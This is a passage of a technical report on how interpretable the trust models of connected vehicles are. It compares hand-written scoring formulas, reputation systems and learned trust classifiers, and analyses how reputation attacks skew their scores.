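# Interpretability of learned trust models in safety-critical systems

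## What a trust model decides and why it matters for safety

A trust model is a procedure one machine uses to decide how far to rely on another. It turns evidence about the other machine, or about something that machine has reported, into a number or a yes-or-no decision. In some trust models, engineers choose what counts as evidence and how much weight each item gets. In others, a program learns from recorded examples which patterns go with reliable reports and which go with false ones. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out why a model produced its output. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

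Most of the research is on road vehicles. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and braking to anything nearby, along with warnings of hazards. Suppose vehicle A is approaching a bend when vehicle B, which A has never encountered, warns that a stopped car is blocking the lane on the far side. A's cameras and radar cannot see round the bend. A may hit the stopped car if it ignores a true warning, or be hit from behind if it brakes hard for a false one.

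A vehicle has little time to decide whether to trust a message. Under the US standard, each vehicle sends its routine safety message ten times a second, and a car doing 108 km/h travels three metres between messages. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) treats that 100-millisecond interval as the window for the whole decision. In Medam's design, a program on board has 10 milliseconds to accept a message, drop it, quarantine it or pass it to a roadside computer, which then has up to 50 more. These figures are targets, since Medam ran no simulation. The useful part of the proposal is that it treats rejecting a real message as a safety failure, as well as accepting a fake one. Medam writes that a filter has "traded one failure mode for another" if it throws away a real braking alert to stop a fake one.

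### What a signature proves

Cryptography solves part of the problem. A vehicle that enrols in a credential system receives a pair of keys and a certificate signed by a trusted authority. It signs each outgoing message with its private key and attaches the certificate, and the receiver checks the signature before acting. The keys sit in a tamper-resistant unit, as *SECREDAS* (2023) describes, so an outsider would struggle to forge a message. By checking the signature, A can confirm that an enrolled device sent the warning and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether there is a car beyond the bend.

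Vehicles can receive what Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues call "authenticated-but-wrong data" in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021). (V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", is the industry's name for this radio traffic.) *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (2021) describes how an attacker with valid credentials could provoke emergency braking by reporting a position in the gap between two real cars. An honest sender can also be mistaken. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (2022) gives the example of a damaged GPS sensor that supplies the wrong position. An honest car can also be tricked. According to *SECREDAS*, a bag of ice close to a sensor might make a car warn others of a slippery road in the middle of summer.

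The sender's motive makes no difference to a car that has to decide whether to brake. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, accordingly applies the term "misbehaving" to any station, faulty or malicious, that sends false or misleading messages under valid certificates. Misbehaviour detection means finding such messages, and a trust model is one way to do it.

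Authorities can revoke the certificates they issue. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the design of the US credential system, in which vehicles report suspicious messages to a central authority that investigates and, where necessary, revokes the offender's credentials. ETSI's specification states that reporting is not a real-time process and that a vehicle does not wait for a ruling on the station it has reported, so revocation protects cars that meet the offender later more than it protects A.

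Enrolment also does not guarantee good sensors. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *White Paper on Trustworthiness in Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)* (2025) reports that, under the current European arrangements, manufacturers declare their own compliance and data are assumed to be accurate, with no scheme for assessing them. The consortium is an industry body with no obvious reason to exaggerate these gaps. Messages include a figure for the sender's confidence in its measurements, but the sender also supplies that figure.

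### Scores and thresholds

A trustor is a party that must decide whether to rely on another party, the trustee. *Trust Management in the Internet of Vehicles* (Voon, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee can carry out an action in the way the trustor expects. Here A is the trustor and B is the trustee, and the roles reverse when A broadcasts something that B might use.

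Most trust models output a trust score, usually from 0 to 1. The trustor acts on the information it receives only if the score is above a trust threshold. Some designs use two thresholds. In *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023), a central coordinator keeps a running trust score for every vehicle. The lower threshold is below 0.5 and the upper threshold is 1 minus the lower, so a lower threshold of 0.2 gives an upper threshold of 0.8. The evidence is mixed for vehicles that score between the two.

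It helps to keep the score and the threshold separate, because the score depends on the evidence about B, while the threshold depends on what happens if A gets it wrong. 5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, bases its method on this separation. The car computes the score on the road, while engineers set the threshold at the design stage from a risk assessment. The paper's worked example resembles the one above, except that B is braking hard. One part of the score, "belief", measures how strongly the evidence supports relying on B, and A needs a belief of at least 0.52 to use B's position data. A has three pieces of evidence about B's data and software. If one of them is unfavourable, belief is 0.66, which is high enough for A to use the position data,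 but if two are unfavourable, it drops to 0.43, which is too low.

The figure of 0.52 deserves limited weight because it rests partly on a baseline of 0.2, which 5GAA assumed for the illustration and leaves each manufacturer to set. The example does show that A may have ignored B either because the evidence was poor or because someone at the design stage chose to require a lot of it. An investigator who looks only at the score will miss the second explanation.

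Raising the threshold also means that A brakes for fewer false warnings but ignores more true ones. The right setting depends on the circumstances. A needless stop does little harm when the road behind A is empty, but it may do a great deal when a lorry is close behind. Missing a true warning can also be dangerous. For a braking message that never arrives on a busy motorway, 5GAA's hazard table lists rear-end collisions with life-threatening injuries "or worse", and a trust model that wrongly discards the message leaves A in much the same position.

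### Judging the sender, the message or both

Voon and colleagues divide trust models for vehicles by what they evaluate. Node-centric models evaluate the sender, B, by its past behavior, such as whether its messages arrived reliably and how often A and B have interacted. Data-centric models evaluate the message by checking whether the reported position lies on a road, whether it fits B's previous messages, and whether A's sensors or other cars contradict it. Hybrid models do both. In one that Voon and colleagues describe, the receiving vehicle first excludes senders by a distance criterion and then rates the quality of the information from those that remain.

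The bend shows why neither kind of judgement is enough alone. A has no history with B, so a node-centric model has almost nothing to work on. Privacy rules make this worse, because vehicles change their certificates frequently to avoid being tracked. *Enhancing Trust Management System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning Methods* (Xu, Zhang and Liu, 2025) points out that a trustor may therefore have to compute trust afresh for the same vehicle under each new identity. A may even have met B before under a different one. A data-centric model has a different difficulty, because A's sensors cannot reach the place where the stopped car would be. A careful sender can also deserve a high score and still send a false warning if its sensor has been fooled, as with the bag of ice.

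A trustor's evidence can also be direct or come from others. Direct evidence is what A observes through its own sensors or dealings with B, and recommendations are what others tell A about B. Xu and colleagues note that vehicles turn to recommendations from neighbouring cars or roadside units when they don't have enough direct evidence, as at the bend.

A recommendation is itself a message, so the receiver must decide how far to trust the recommender. The usual remedy is to give the recommendation less weight when the receiver trusts its sender less. In 5GAA's example, vehicle A weights B's opinion of B's own sensor by A's trust in B. The calculation assumes that B trusts its sensor completely, but a car with ice beside its sensor would presumably do so too. Agreement among many vehicles offers only limited protection, because a single attacker can pose as many vehicles. Medam describes this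 as a Sybil attack, in which dozens or hundreds of phantom cars send messages that appear to confirm one another.

### The same decision elsewhere

Other machines face versions of A's problem. In a platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together under automatic control, each follower relies on what the vehicles ahead report. The group may also have to choose a leader, which Xu and colleagues list among the uses of a trust score. A drone in a group may have to decide whether to change course because another drone reports an obstacle. An industrial controller may have to decide whether to open a valve based on one remote pressure reading. A software agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, may have to decide whether to build on another agent's result or check it first.

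The settings differ in how much time the trustor has and how much harm a mistake can do. A software agent often has time to ask for a second opinion, but Vehicle A usually does not, and a car in a platoon may have even less because it follows the next car more closely. In every setting, a trustor has a claim it cannot fully verify, some evidence about the claim or its source, and an action that depends on whether it trusts the claim.

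### Three things called trust

The word "trust" causes confusion because at least three lines of research use it. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, distinguish two of them. "Artificial trust" is a machine's estimate of how trustworthy another party is. In their example, a service robot helping someone lay a table learns that the person often drops dishes and offers to carry the dishes itself. "Natural trust" is a machine's estimate of how much another party trusts the machine. A car makes this kind of estimate when it tries to predict whether its driver is about to take back the wheel.

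A much larger body of work covers whether and why people trust robots, automation and artificial intelligence, and it typically relies on questionnaires and observed behaviour. It becomes relevant when someone has to decide whether to believe an explanation of what vehicle A did.

This report is mainly about artificial trust, and "trust model" means a model of that kind. The literatures on trust overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Vinanzi and colleagues narrowed 1,916 search results to 101 papers, excluding cybersecurity, which includes much of the vehicle research, and explainable AI, which studies how people can understand a model's output. They had sound reasons for doing so in a review of robotics. Still, a search for "trust" and "explanation" together mostly finds work on whether explanations make people trust machines, and much less on why one machine trusted another.

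### What it means to explain a decision

There are two broad ways to learn why A braked. An interpretable model has a structure that a person can read and follow from input to output. If A's rule is to brake whenever the reported position lies on its road and at least two other cars ahead are slowing down, an engineer can look up the values and see which conditions held. A post-hoc explanation of a decision comes from a separate method, applied after training to a model that nobody can read directly. If A uses a large neural network and ignores B's warning, a post-hoc method might attribute most of the low score to a sudden jump in B's stated position.

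Such a report may be wrong, so it needs its own standard: faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. If the network actually gave B a low score because of the time of day, the explanation about the jump in position is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, because an engineer who believes it will repair the wrong thing.

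Engineers want explanations before release to learn what the model depends on, and investigators want them after a crash to learn why it ignored a true warning. Nobody will read one during the 100 milliseconds in which A decides. Medam argues that once automatic systems drop messages and quarantine senders, the interpretability of those decisions becomes a regulatory and operational requirement. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium sees a growing need for audit trails, but adds that they must be reconciled with the anonymity of road users.

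When people write the trust criteria by hand, such an inquiry can at least start from a recorded decision, for example that the share of messages delivered would count as evidence of reliability. Learned models remove that starting point. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage, saying that machine-learning models "need not predefine fixed trust criteria" because they extract features from the data automatically. In the next sentence they add that predefined metrics remain valuable for making the models explainable, but they do not say there how to reconcile the two claims.

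Engineers still choose which data go in and which past messages to label as false, but the model learns its own criteria from them. It may have learned to look for something any engineer would accept as evidence, such as a position that contradicts the radar, or for something irrelevant, such as a feature of the simulator that produced the false messages. A good score on similar data would not show which it had learned. If nobody fixed the criteria in advance, what can anyone say afterwards about why the model trusted B or did not?

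## Trust criteria written by hand

When engineers fix the trust criteria in advance, they write a formula that combines a few measurable quantities, called trust metrics, into a score. An investigator who has the recorded inputs can recompute the score one vehicle gave another and see how the formula produced it.

### The usual metrics

Voon and colleagues list the metrics that recur in research on vehicles. Here are five of them, as A would apply them to B.

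| Metric | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Packet delivery ratio | messages delivered ÷ messages sent | 90 of 100 arrive: 0.9 |
| Trajectory similarity | cosine of the angle between the two cars' movement vectors (their dot product ÷ the product of their lengths) | same direction: 1; at right angles: 0; opposite: −1 |
| Familiarity | neighbours that A and B share ÷ all A's neighbours | 3 of 10: 0.3 |
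| Timeliness | η ÷ t^ε, where t is the time since A and B interacted | with η = ε = 1: 0.5 after two seconds, 0.1 after ten |
| Interaction frequency | A's interactions with B ÷ A's interactions with all its neighbours | 6 of 40: 0.15 |

The formulas can give invalid results. Engineers choose the constants η and ε, and if they set both to 1, an interaction a tenth of a second old scores 10 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The similarity formula divides by zero when a car is stationary, because the car's movement vector has length zero. B may well have stopped behind the obstruction it is warning about.

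Plausibility checks test the content of a message. If B's stated position jumps 40 metres between two messages a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is 400 metres a second. A can also compare B's stated speed with its successive positions, which are inconsistent if B reports 30 metres a second but advances only one metre per message. Other checks test whether a report is still relevant to the receiver. In *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026), each vehicle discards a report if the event is more than 800 metres away or the report is too old, with a longer time limit for more serious events.

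Engineers can turn these checks into a score by recording the share of recent messages that passed, so that six passes in ten give a plausibility of 0.6. The checks catch only impossible claims, so a false report of a car standing in a real lane, just out of A's sight, passes.

### Choosing the weights

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine metrics. The engineer gives each metric a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each metric by its weight and adds the results. About half of the eleven recent vehicle schemes that Abasıkeleş-Turgut tabulates use a weighted average to calculate their network-wide score.

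Suppose B has a delivery ratio of 0.9, a plausibility of 0.6 and a familiarity of 0.3, and A acts only on scores above 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69,

and A trusts B. Another engineer, who thinks familiarity matters more, chooses 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The score becomes

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.57,

and A refuses the same vehicle on the same evidence. Many designers use a plain average, which Voon and colleagues put down to its simplicity, but equal weights are still a choice. Here they give exactly 0.6, so the decision depends on whether the rule requires a score "above" 0.6 or "at least" 0.6.

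A weighted sum also lets a good metric make up for a bad one. *GLST* (2026), a defence for cars that pool their sensor data, adds its three trust scores for this reason. Multiplying them could let one unstable low value make an honest car seem untrustworthy, whereas with addition the other scores can still expose an attacker who has weakened one of them. The choice matters a lot for B, whose three metrics multiply to only 0.16. But with the first set of weights, a car with perfect delivery and familiarity but zero plausibility scores 0.7, so A would trust it even though every position it reports is impossible.

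*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) describes a scheme in which the receiver multiplies the previous forwarder's judgement of an event by its own trust in that forwarder. The receiver can therefore reject a true message because it came through a car with a low trust score.

People also set numbers other than weights by hand. In *A trust management framework for vehicular ad hoc networks* (2024), an ordinary vehicle starts with a trust score of 0.45, becomes trusted at 0.5, can never rise above 0.9, and loses most of its privileges at 0.05. The stated purpose of the starting value is to let newcomers reach 0.5 fairly quickly. A designer more worried about newcomers than about delays could defend a lower starting value.

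### Counting good and bad experiences

Other models start from a record of past dealings. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave the best-known formula, which they designed for online marketplaces. After r good and s bad interactions, the score is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2).

The formula comes from probability theory. A treats the chance that B will behave well next time as unknown and, before any dealings, considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each interaction shifts probability towards the values that better fit B's record. After r good interactions and s bad ones, the result is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is its mean, (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2). A stranger therefore gets 0.5, while eight good interactions and two bad ones give 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

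Two good interactions and no bad ones also give 0.75. A vehicle with a known flaw therefore gets the same score as one that A has barely interacted with, although an engineer might want to treat them differently.

Subjective logic, which Jøsang also developed, distinguishes the two cases. It replaces the single number with an opinion consisting of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. In the version that 5GAA uses for its braking example, r good interactions and s bad ones give a belief of r ÷ (r + s + 2), a disbelief of s ÷ (r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). The vehicle with eight good interactions and two bad ones gets about (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), and the vehicle with two good interactions and no bad ones gets (0.5, 0, 0.5). To return to a single score, A multiplies the uncertainty by a base rate, usually 0.5, and adds the result to belief. Both vehicles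 then score 0.75 again.

The 2 in these formulas controls how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. 5GAA concedes that engineers may set it by rule of thumb and that nobody has settled how to determine it exactly.

Subjective logic also has rules for using other parties' opinions. "Discounting" weakens an opinion according to the trustor's trust in its source, and "fusion" combines several opinions into one. The choice of rule can decide the outcome, as 5GAA's own figures show. Besides the minimum belief of 0.52, A requires disbelief of at most 0.175 and uncertainty of at most 0.4. If two of A's three pieces of evidence about B's data are favourable, A's direct opinion is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which fails on belief and disbelief. B passes only because A also counts B's complete confidence in its own sensor. A's opinion of B has a belief of just 0.33, but the calculation adds half of the remaining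 uncertainty to that belief and multiplies B's confidence by the total, about 0.66. Fusing the result with A's direct opinion gives (0.66, 0.11, 0.23).

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a stricter discounting rule, which multiplies by the belief alone. With the same figures, it yields about (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), and A refuses B because the belief is 0.02 too low. B's statement about itself counts as four favourable observations under the first rule and one under the second. An auditor could follow either calculation line by line and still not know which rule A should use.

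### Rules in words and trust across a network

Fuzzy logic lets engineers write criteria in something close to ordinary language. They decide how well each value fits a word such as "high" or "medium". A delivery ratio of 0.9 might count as "high" to degree 0.8, while a plausibility of 0.6 counts as "medium" to degree 0.8 and "high" to degree 0.2. One rule might set trust at 0.9 if delivery and plausibility are both high, and another might set it at 0.5 if delivery is high and plausibility is medium. Each rule applies as strongly as its weakest condition, so the first has a strength of 0.2 and the second 0.8. Weighting each rule's trust value by its strength gives a score of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

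Voon and colleagues describe a scheme that uses fuzzy logic to judge senders by experience, plausibility and accuracy. The rules are easy to read, but much of the judgement depends on how "high" and "medium" are defined, and readers are less likely to check those definitions. 5GAA preferred subjective logic partly because fuzzy logic has no built-in way to merge conflicting sources.

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each party scores every other party by subtracting its bad experiences with them from its good ones, replaces negative scores with zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then asks the parties it trusts whom they trust. If A places 0.75 of its trust in B and 0.25 in C, B places half of its trust in D, and C places all of its trust in D, then A's trust in D is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 =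 0.625. Repeating this step brings in the opinions of more distant parties, and in a sufficiently connected network every party arrives at the same list of scores. The list is an eigenvector of the table of trust values, which explains the name.

EigenTrust's handwritten formula fits on one line, but an investigator would need everybody's records to explain a single party's score, because the score depends on all of them. The scores also add up to 1 across the network, so each tends to shrink as the network grows, and a fixed threshold such as 0.6 would make no sense. The trustor gives zero both to a party with a bad record and to a complete stranger.

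### What tracing the score can settle

An investigator can trace the score for a single pair of vehicles. With the second set of weights above, she can establish that A refused B because the score of 0.57 was below the threshold of 0.6, and that a plausibility above 0.7 would have reversed the decision. She does not need a post-hoc explanation, which might be unfaithful to the model, because the calculation is itself the model.

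Justifying a weight of 0.4 for familiarity rather than 0.2 requires evidence from outside the calculation, such as a record of how often vehicles with a given score sent accurate information. Some designers use a program to fit the weights to such records.

Better weights would not fix a metric that has little to do with trustworthiness. Voon and colleagues value familiarity because it helps messages spread over a wider area, which is useful in a network but gives A little reason to believe B. The delivery ratio drops when a lorry blocks the radio signal, and a sender of false messages can keep it near 1 with a good antenna.

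A reader cannot tell from the formula alone how a hand-written trust model will perform against someone trying to beat it. Designers have to test that separately, and they do not always do so. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* describes a scheme whose evaluation measured delay and errors in the trust calculation in congested traffic but included no attacker.

### Attacks on the score

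Voon and colleagues describe several trust-related attacks, which exploit the way a model gathers its evidence. In a self-promotion attack, a vehicle inflates its own reputation, for instance by inventing other identities to vouch for it. In ballot-stuffing, a group of vehicles inflates an accomplice's reputation. In bad-mouthing, the group damages an honest vehicle's reputation. In an on-off attack, a vehicle alternates between good and bad behaviour so that its score never falls far enough to reveal the attack.

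These attacks are older than connected cars. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had first earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales.

The beta score is easy to distort if A simply adds the experiences other vehicles report to its own. B's eight good interactions and two bad ones give it a score of 0.75. If three attackers each claim to have had ten bad experiences with B, the score falls to 9 ÷ 42 = 0.21. Three accomplices who each claim ten good experiences can raise the score of a vehicle with ten bad interactions and no good ones from 0.08 to 0.74.

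An on-off attacker needs no accomplices. Suppose it sends 25 true messages, which gives it a score of 26 ÷ 27 = 0.96, and then starts to lie. After k lies, its score is 26 ÷ (27 + k). With a threshold of 0.6, A still trusts the attacker after 16 lies, when the score is 0.605, so A also acts on the seventeenth. The score then drops to 0.59. Two true messages bring it back above the threshold, and after that the attacker can continue indefinitely with about two lies for every three true messages.

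The example is favourable to the defender because it assumes that A recognises each lie immediately after acting on it. Even one lie is unacceptable if it causes a collision.

### How designers respond

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which A multiplies its existing totals before adding each new experience. With a factor of 0.9, the 25 good messages leave the attacker with a score of 0.91, and A acts on five lies instead of seventeen before the score falls below 0.6. Forgetting later helps the attacker, however, because A also forgets the lies, and two honest messages still bring the attacker's score back above 0.6.

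Designers can also make bad behaviour lower trust more than good behaviour raises it. If each lie counts as five bad interactions and nothing fades, A acts on four lies, and the attacker then needs six honest messages to recover. This rule also penalises honest vehicles with imperfect sensors. The trust score of a car that is mistaken one time in eight would settle at about 0.58, and the car would permanently lose A's trust.

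Abasıkeleş-Turgut ties the penalty for a false report to the importance of the event. The attacker in this design tells the truth about potholes to build a reputation, then lies about an accident near a school. A vehicle gains trust slowly and loses it quickly, especially after a false report about a severe event in a critical place. The penalty also depends on how reliable the two vehicles' observations were, which partly protects vehicles that make honest mistakes.

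In simulations with up to a quarter of the vehicles attacking, this scheme wrongly flagged between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% for the beta score. It also did better overall under all eight attacks tested. However, it took longer than the beta score to detect attackers, and it did less well against on-off attacks as the number of attackers grew. Every message within range arrived in the simulations, so performance on a real road could be worse.

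Discounting helps against bad-mouthing and ballot-stuffing. Suppose A's belief in C is 0.5, and C's opinion of B is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Under the stricter discounting rule, A's opinion of B becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). A treats most of what C has told it as unknown, without concluding that C is lying.

A vehicle that reports road conditions truthfully may still lie about other vehicles, so a good score as a sender does not guarantee reliable feedback. Abasıkeleş-Turgut therefore separately rates each vehicle's credibility as a recommender, based on how systematically its feedback departs from that of other witnesses. The method relies on honest witnesses outnumbering dishonest ones. When attackers colluded fully and falsified both their reports and their feedback, every scheme in the comparison broke down once attackers made up about a third of the vehicles.

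### Explicit criteria in current research

Researchers continue to build on explicit criteria, and subjective logic has attracted particular interest in Europe. CONNECT, a European research project whose results 5GAA draws on, built a framework for quantifying trust with subjective logic and evidence gathered while the vehicle is running. The framework is described in CORDIS, the EU's research database, as the first of its kind. Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024) set out such a framework for vehicle components that have to decide whether to trust the data they receive.

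Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*, tested a software prototype in a simulation of cars that use each other's messages to keep their distance. Under three kinds of false-data attack, the version that combined several security mechanisms had 86% fewer crashes than one that relied on a single mechanism, such as misbehaviour detection. This large effect supports combining sources of evidence, but the comparison does not show that subjective logic combines them better than a weighted sum would.

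Other designs differ mainly in whose evidence they use. In *CATS* (2025), vehicles vote on each other's reliability, and a central authority uses the votes to decide which vehicles the others may rely on. Vehicles keep checking an excluded sender's messages, so it can regain trust.

In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) argue against majority voting because some vehicles are better placed to see than others. They rank vehicles by qualities such as distance from a pedestrian and viewing angle. One vehicle outranks another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on one. This avoids weights but leaves some pairs unranked, such as a nearer car with a poor angle and a more distant car with a good one.

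The most recent of these designs, from *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), addresses a weakness in pooled scores when cars share lists of the objects they detect. Suppose car B reports 19 objects correctly in every frame and hides a twentieth, an oncoming car. A pooled beta score for B settles at about 0.95, and watching B for longer does not help, because the true reports accumulate along with the lie. A separate score for the hidden car falls to 0.01 after a hundred frames.

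Liu and colleagues keep separate beta scores of this kind for suspicious combinations of sender and object, give old evidence less weight over time, and cap the sender's overall trust at its lowest score. Their method scored up to 0.427 higher than an earlier Bayesian method that pools its evidence, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating attackers from honest cars scores 1.

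The design also makes a refusal easier to explain, since the lowest score identifies the object in dispute. But if no other vehicle can see round the bend, A has nothing to compare B's report with, and the separate score stays at its starting value. In one version of the system, the cars exchange the internal features of a neural network, which the receiver must decode into objects before comparing them. An investigator can trace the trust score back to a detected object, but the reasons for the detection lie in features that the network learned and nobody specified.

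## What is learned in a learned trust model

Xu and colleagues claim that machine learning removes the need for predefined criteria, which is nearly right for some trust models and mostly wrong for others. Training usually means adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels attached to past examples, such as "honest" or "malicious". Designers can use training to weight metrics that people defined, or to find the boundary between parties to trust and parties to refuse. They can also let a model form its own features from raw messages, or learn when to change a score or threshold. People still make some of the decisions in every case.

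| Part that training sets | What people still decide |
|---|---|
| Weights | The metrics and the labels |
| Boundary | The metrics, and which side counts as trustworthy |
| Features | Which message fields go in, and the labels |
| Changes to a score or threshold | The score formula, the possible changes, and the reward for a good decision |

In most published vehicle trust models, people choose the metrics. Voon and colleagues tabulate 21 learning-based systems, seven each for conventional machine learning, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Going by their descriptions, at least 18 take named quantities as inputs, such as delivery ratio, familiarity or a reputation score. Of the other three, one extracts its features with a neural network, one combines learned features with hand-written checks on location and timing,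 and one is listed without input metrics.

At least five of the seven deep learning systems that Voon and colleagues survey start from quantities that people had already defined, even though they describe automatic feature learning as the crucial difference between deep and conventional machine learning. One network's only inputs are each vehicle's interaction frequency, delivery ratio and reputation. Voon and colleagues chose papers largely for novelty, so the field as a whole may rely even more on hand-made metrics.

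### Learning the weights

In *Trust–SIoT*, Sagar, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) replaced hand-set weights with a small neural network. They studied the "social internet of things", in which devices link to one another because, for example, they share an owner, manufacturer or location.

The network receives five metrics for each pair of devices:

- Direct trust is the beta score, with less weight on old interactions.
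- Benevolence is the average trust that other devices place in the trustee, with more weight on reliable raters.
- Reliability measures how closely a device's ratings of others match their benevolence.
- Recommendation is the opinion of neighbours whose credibility, meaning reliability times benevolence, exceeds a threshold.
- Degree of relationship measures how similar the two devices' links are.

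Reliability and benevolence depend on each other, so the program starts both at 0.5 and recalculates them until they stop changing. In a five-device example, one device has a reliability of 0.97 but a benevolence of 0.26. It rates others fairly, but its credibility is 0.25 because others do not trust it much.

The degree of relationship is already partly learned. A separate model converts each device's links into a list of numbers, and the metric is the cosine of the angle between two such lists. People chose and named the metric, but nobody can readily say what each number in a list represents.

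Sagar and colleagues took their labels from users' ratings of each other on two websites: Advogato, a community of software developers with 51,127 ratings, and Bitcoin-Alpha, a trading site with 22,650. They converted these ratings into three classes, "trustworthy", "neutral" and "untrustworthy", and trained the network on 80% of the data. They tested it on the rest using a micro-averaged F1 score, which for three exclusive classes equals the share of cases classified correctly. The network scored 0.859 for Advogato and 0.785 for Bitcoin-Alpha, slightly ahead of an earlier graph-based model on both.

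Sagar and colleagues describe the network as learning a weight for each metric, which makes it sound more like a weighted sum than it is. A weighted sum of five metrics has five weights, but their network has a hidden layer between its inputs and outputs, and every neuron in that layer has its own five weights. Each neuron also passes on its total only if the total is positive. Suppose one neuron adds direct trust to recommendation and subtracts 1.2. When direct trust is 0.5, raising the recommendation from 0.6 to 0.7 changes nothing, because the total is still not above zero. When direct trust is 0.9, the same rise adds 0.1 to the neuron's output. An investigator who knows exactly what the recommendation is therefore still can't look up a single weight for it.

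The data limit what anyone could learn from interpreting this network. Neither website records relationships between devices, so Sagar and colleagues took those from a separate collection of 16,216 devices in Santander, Spain, and merged them with the ratings. An explanation that gave great importance to relationships might therefore reflect the merger rather than the behaviour of any real device. Sagar and colleagues also do not explain how they turned ratings into the counts of good and bad interactions that direct trust requires. If they used the same ratings as labels, one of the five inputs would partly contain the label the network is trained to predict.

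### Learning where to draw the line

In *A generic trust framework for large-scale open systems using machine learning*, Liu, Tredan and Datta (2011) made an early case for learning the boundary. They proposed that the trustor compare a new transaction with its own earlier ones, instead of relying on others' reports of a stranger's past as in older models. In their example, a man abroad who has heard nothing about a restaurant judges it by its menu, prices, location and number of customers, using his experience of other restaurants.

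They recommend collecting as many features as possible and letting the algorithm discount the irrelevant ones. Xu and colleagues made a similar argument 14 years later. The idea took time to reach vehicles. In *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks*, Talpur and Gurusamy (2021) note that a 2016 overview of trust management for vehicles considered no machine-learning methods.

Liu, Tredan and Datta tested two algorithms. One, linear discriminant analysis, treats each past transaction as a point whose coordinates are its features, and calculates the centres of the successful and unsuccessful groups. It then finds the direction along which the two groups are furthest apart relative to their own spread, and assigns a new transaction to the group whose centre is nearer along that direction. The direction is a list of weights, one for each feature, so the result is a weighted sum with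 a cut-off, both of which a person can read. The other, a decision tree, applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the seller has sold more than 300 items, and at each step uses the test that best separates successes from failures.

They tested discriminant analysis and a decision tree on more than 200,000 transactions from the auction site Allegro. The inputs were the price, the number of items the seller had already sold, and the seller's share of non-positive feedback, all compared within one category of goods. A transaction counted as successful if the buyer left positive feedback. For buyers with more than six past transactions, the combined error rate was below 0.1 for discriminant analysis and below 0.19 for the tree, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test used equal numbers of good and bad transactions, although only about 0.9% of transactions on Allegro had explicitly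 negative feedback.

Vehicles on real roads have no record of who was honest comparable to the feedback auction buyers leave, so some designers let an algorithm create the labels. In *Towards a Machine Learning Driven Trust Management Heuristic*, Siddiqui, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) were concerned that imprecise weights and thresholds would delay detection or cause errors. They took data on 18,226 interactions between ordinary connected devices and treated the devices as vehicles. According to Voon and colleagues, the method calculates interaction frequency, timeliness, delivery ratio and familiarity for 76 vehicles, and a clustering algorithm divides the vehicles into trustworthy and untrustworthy groups. Several classifiers then learn to reproduce that division. The results were very good, and better than those of six other models.

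Results like these are much less impressive than they look. Suppose a designer uses only delivery ratio and familiarity, and the clustering algorithm finds one group centred on (0.9, 0.7) and another centred on (0.5, 0.3). The common k-means method assigns each vehicle to the nearer centre. A little algebra shows that a vehicle then joins the first group whenever

delivery ratio + familiarity > 1.2.

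The designer calls this group "trustworthy", presumably because its values are higher. A classifier that receives the same two metrics only has to learn the sum and the cut-off of 1.2. It could score close to 100% even if no vehicle in the data had lied, or if every vehicle that lied had a good antenna and many neighbours.

*MESMERIC* (Wang, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) adds indirect trust and context to the inputs. Its labels also come from clustering, but with three algorithms instead of one. Voon and colleagues call the scores exceptionally high. Agreement among the three algorithms might show that the groups are distinct, but not that one group is dishonest.

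### Learning the features

Models that work on the messages themselves come closest to the description by Xu and colleagues. In the standard format they set out, a safety message contains the sender's temporary identity, the time, a message number, and the sender's position, speed, acceleration and heading, each with a figure for noise.

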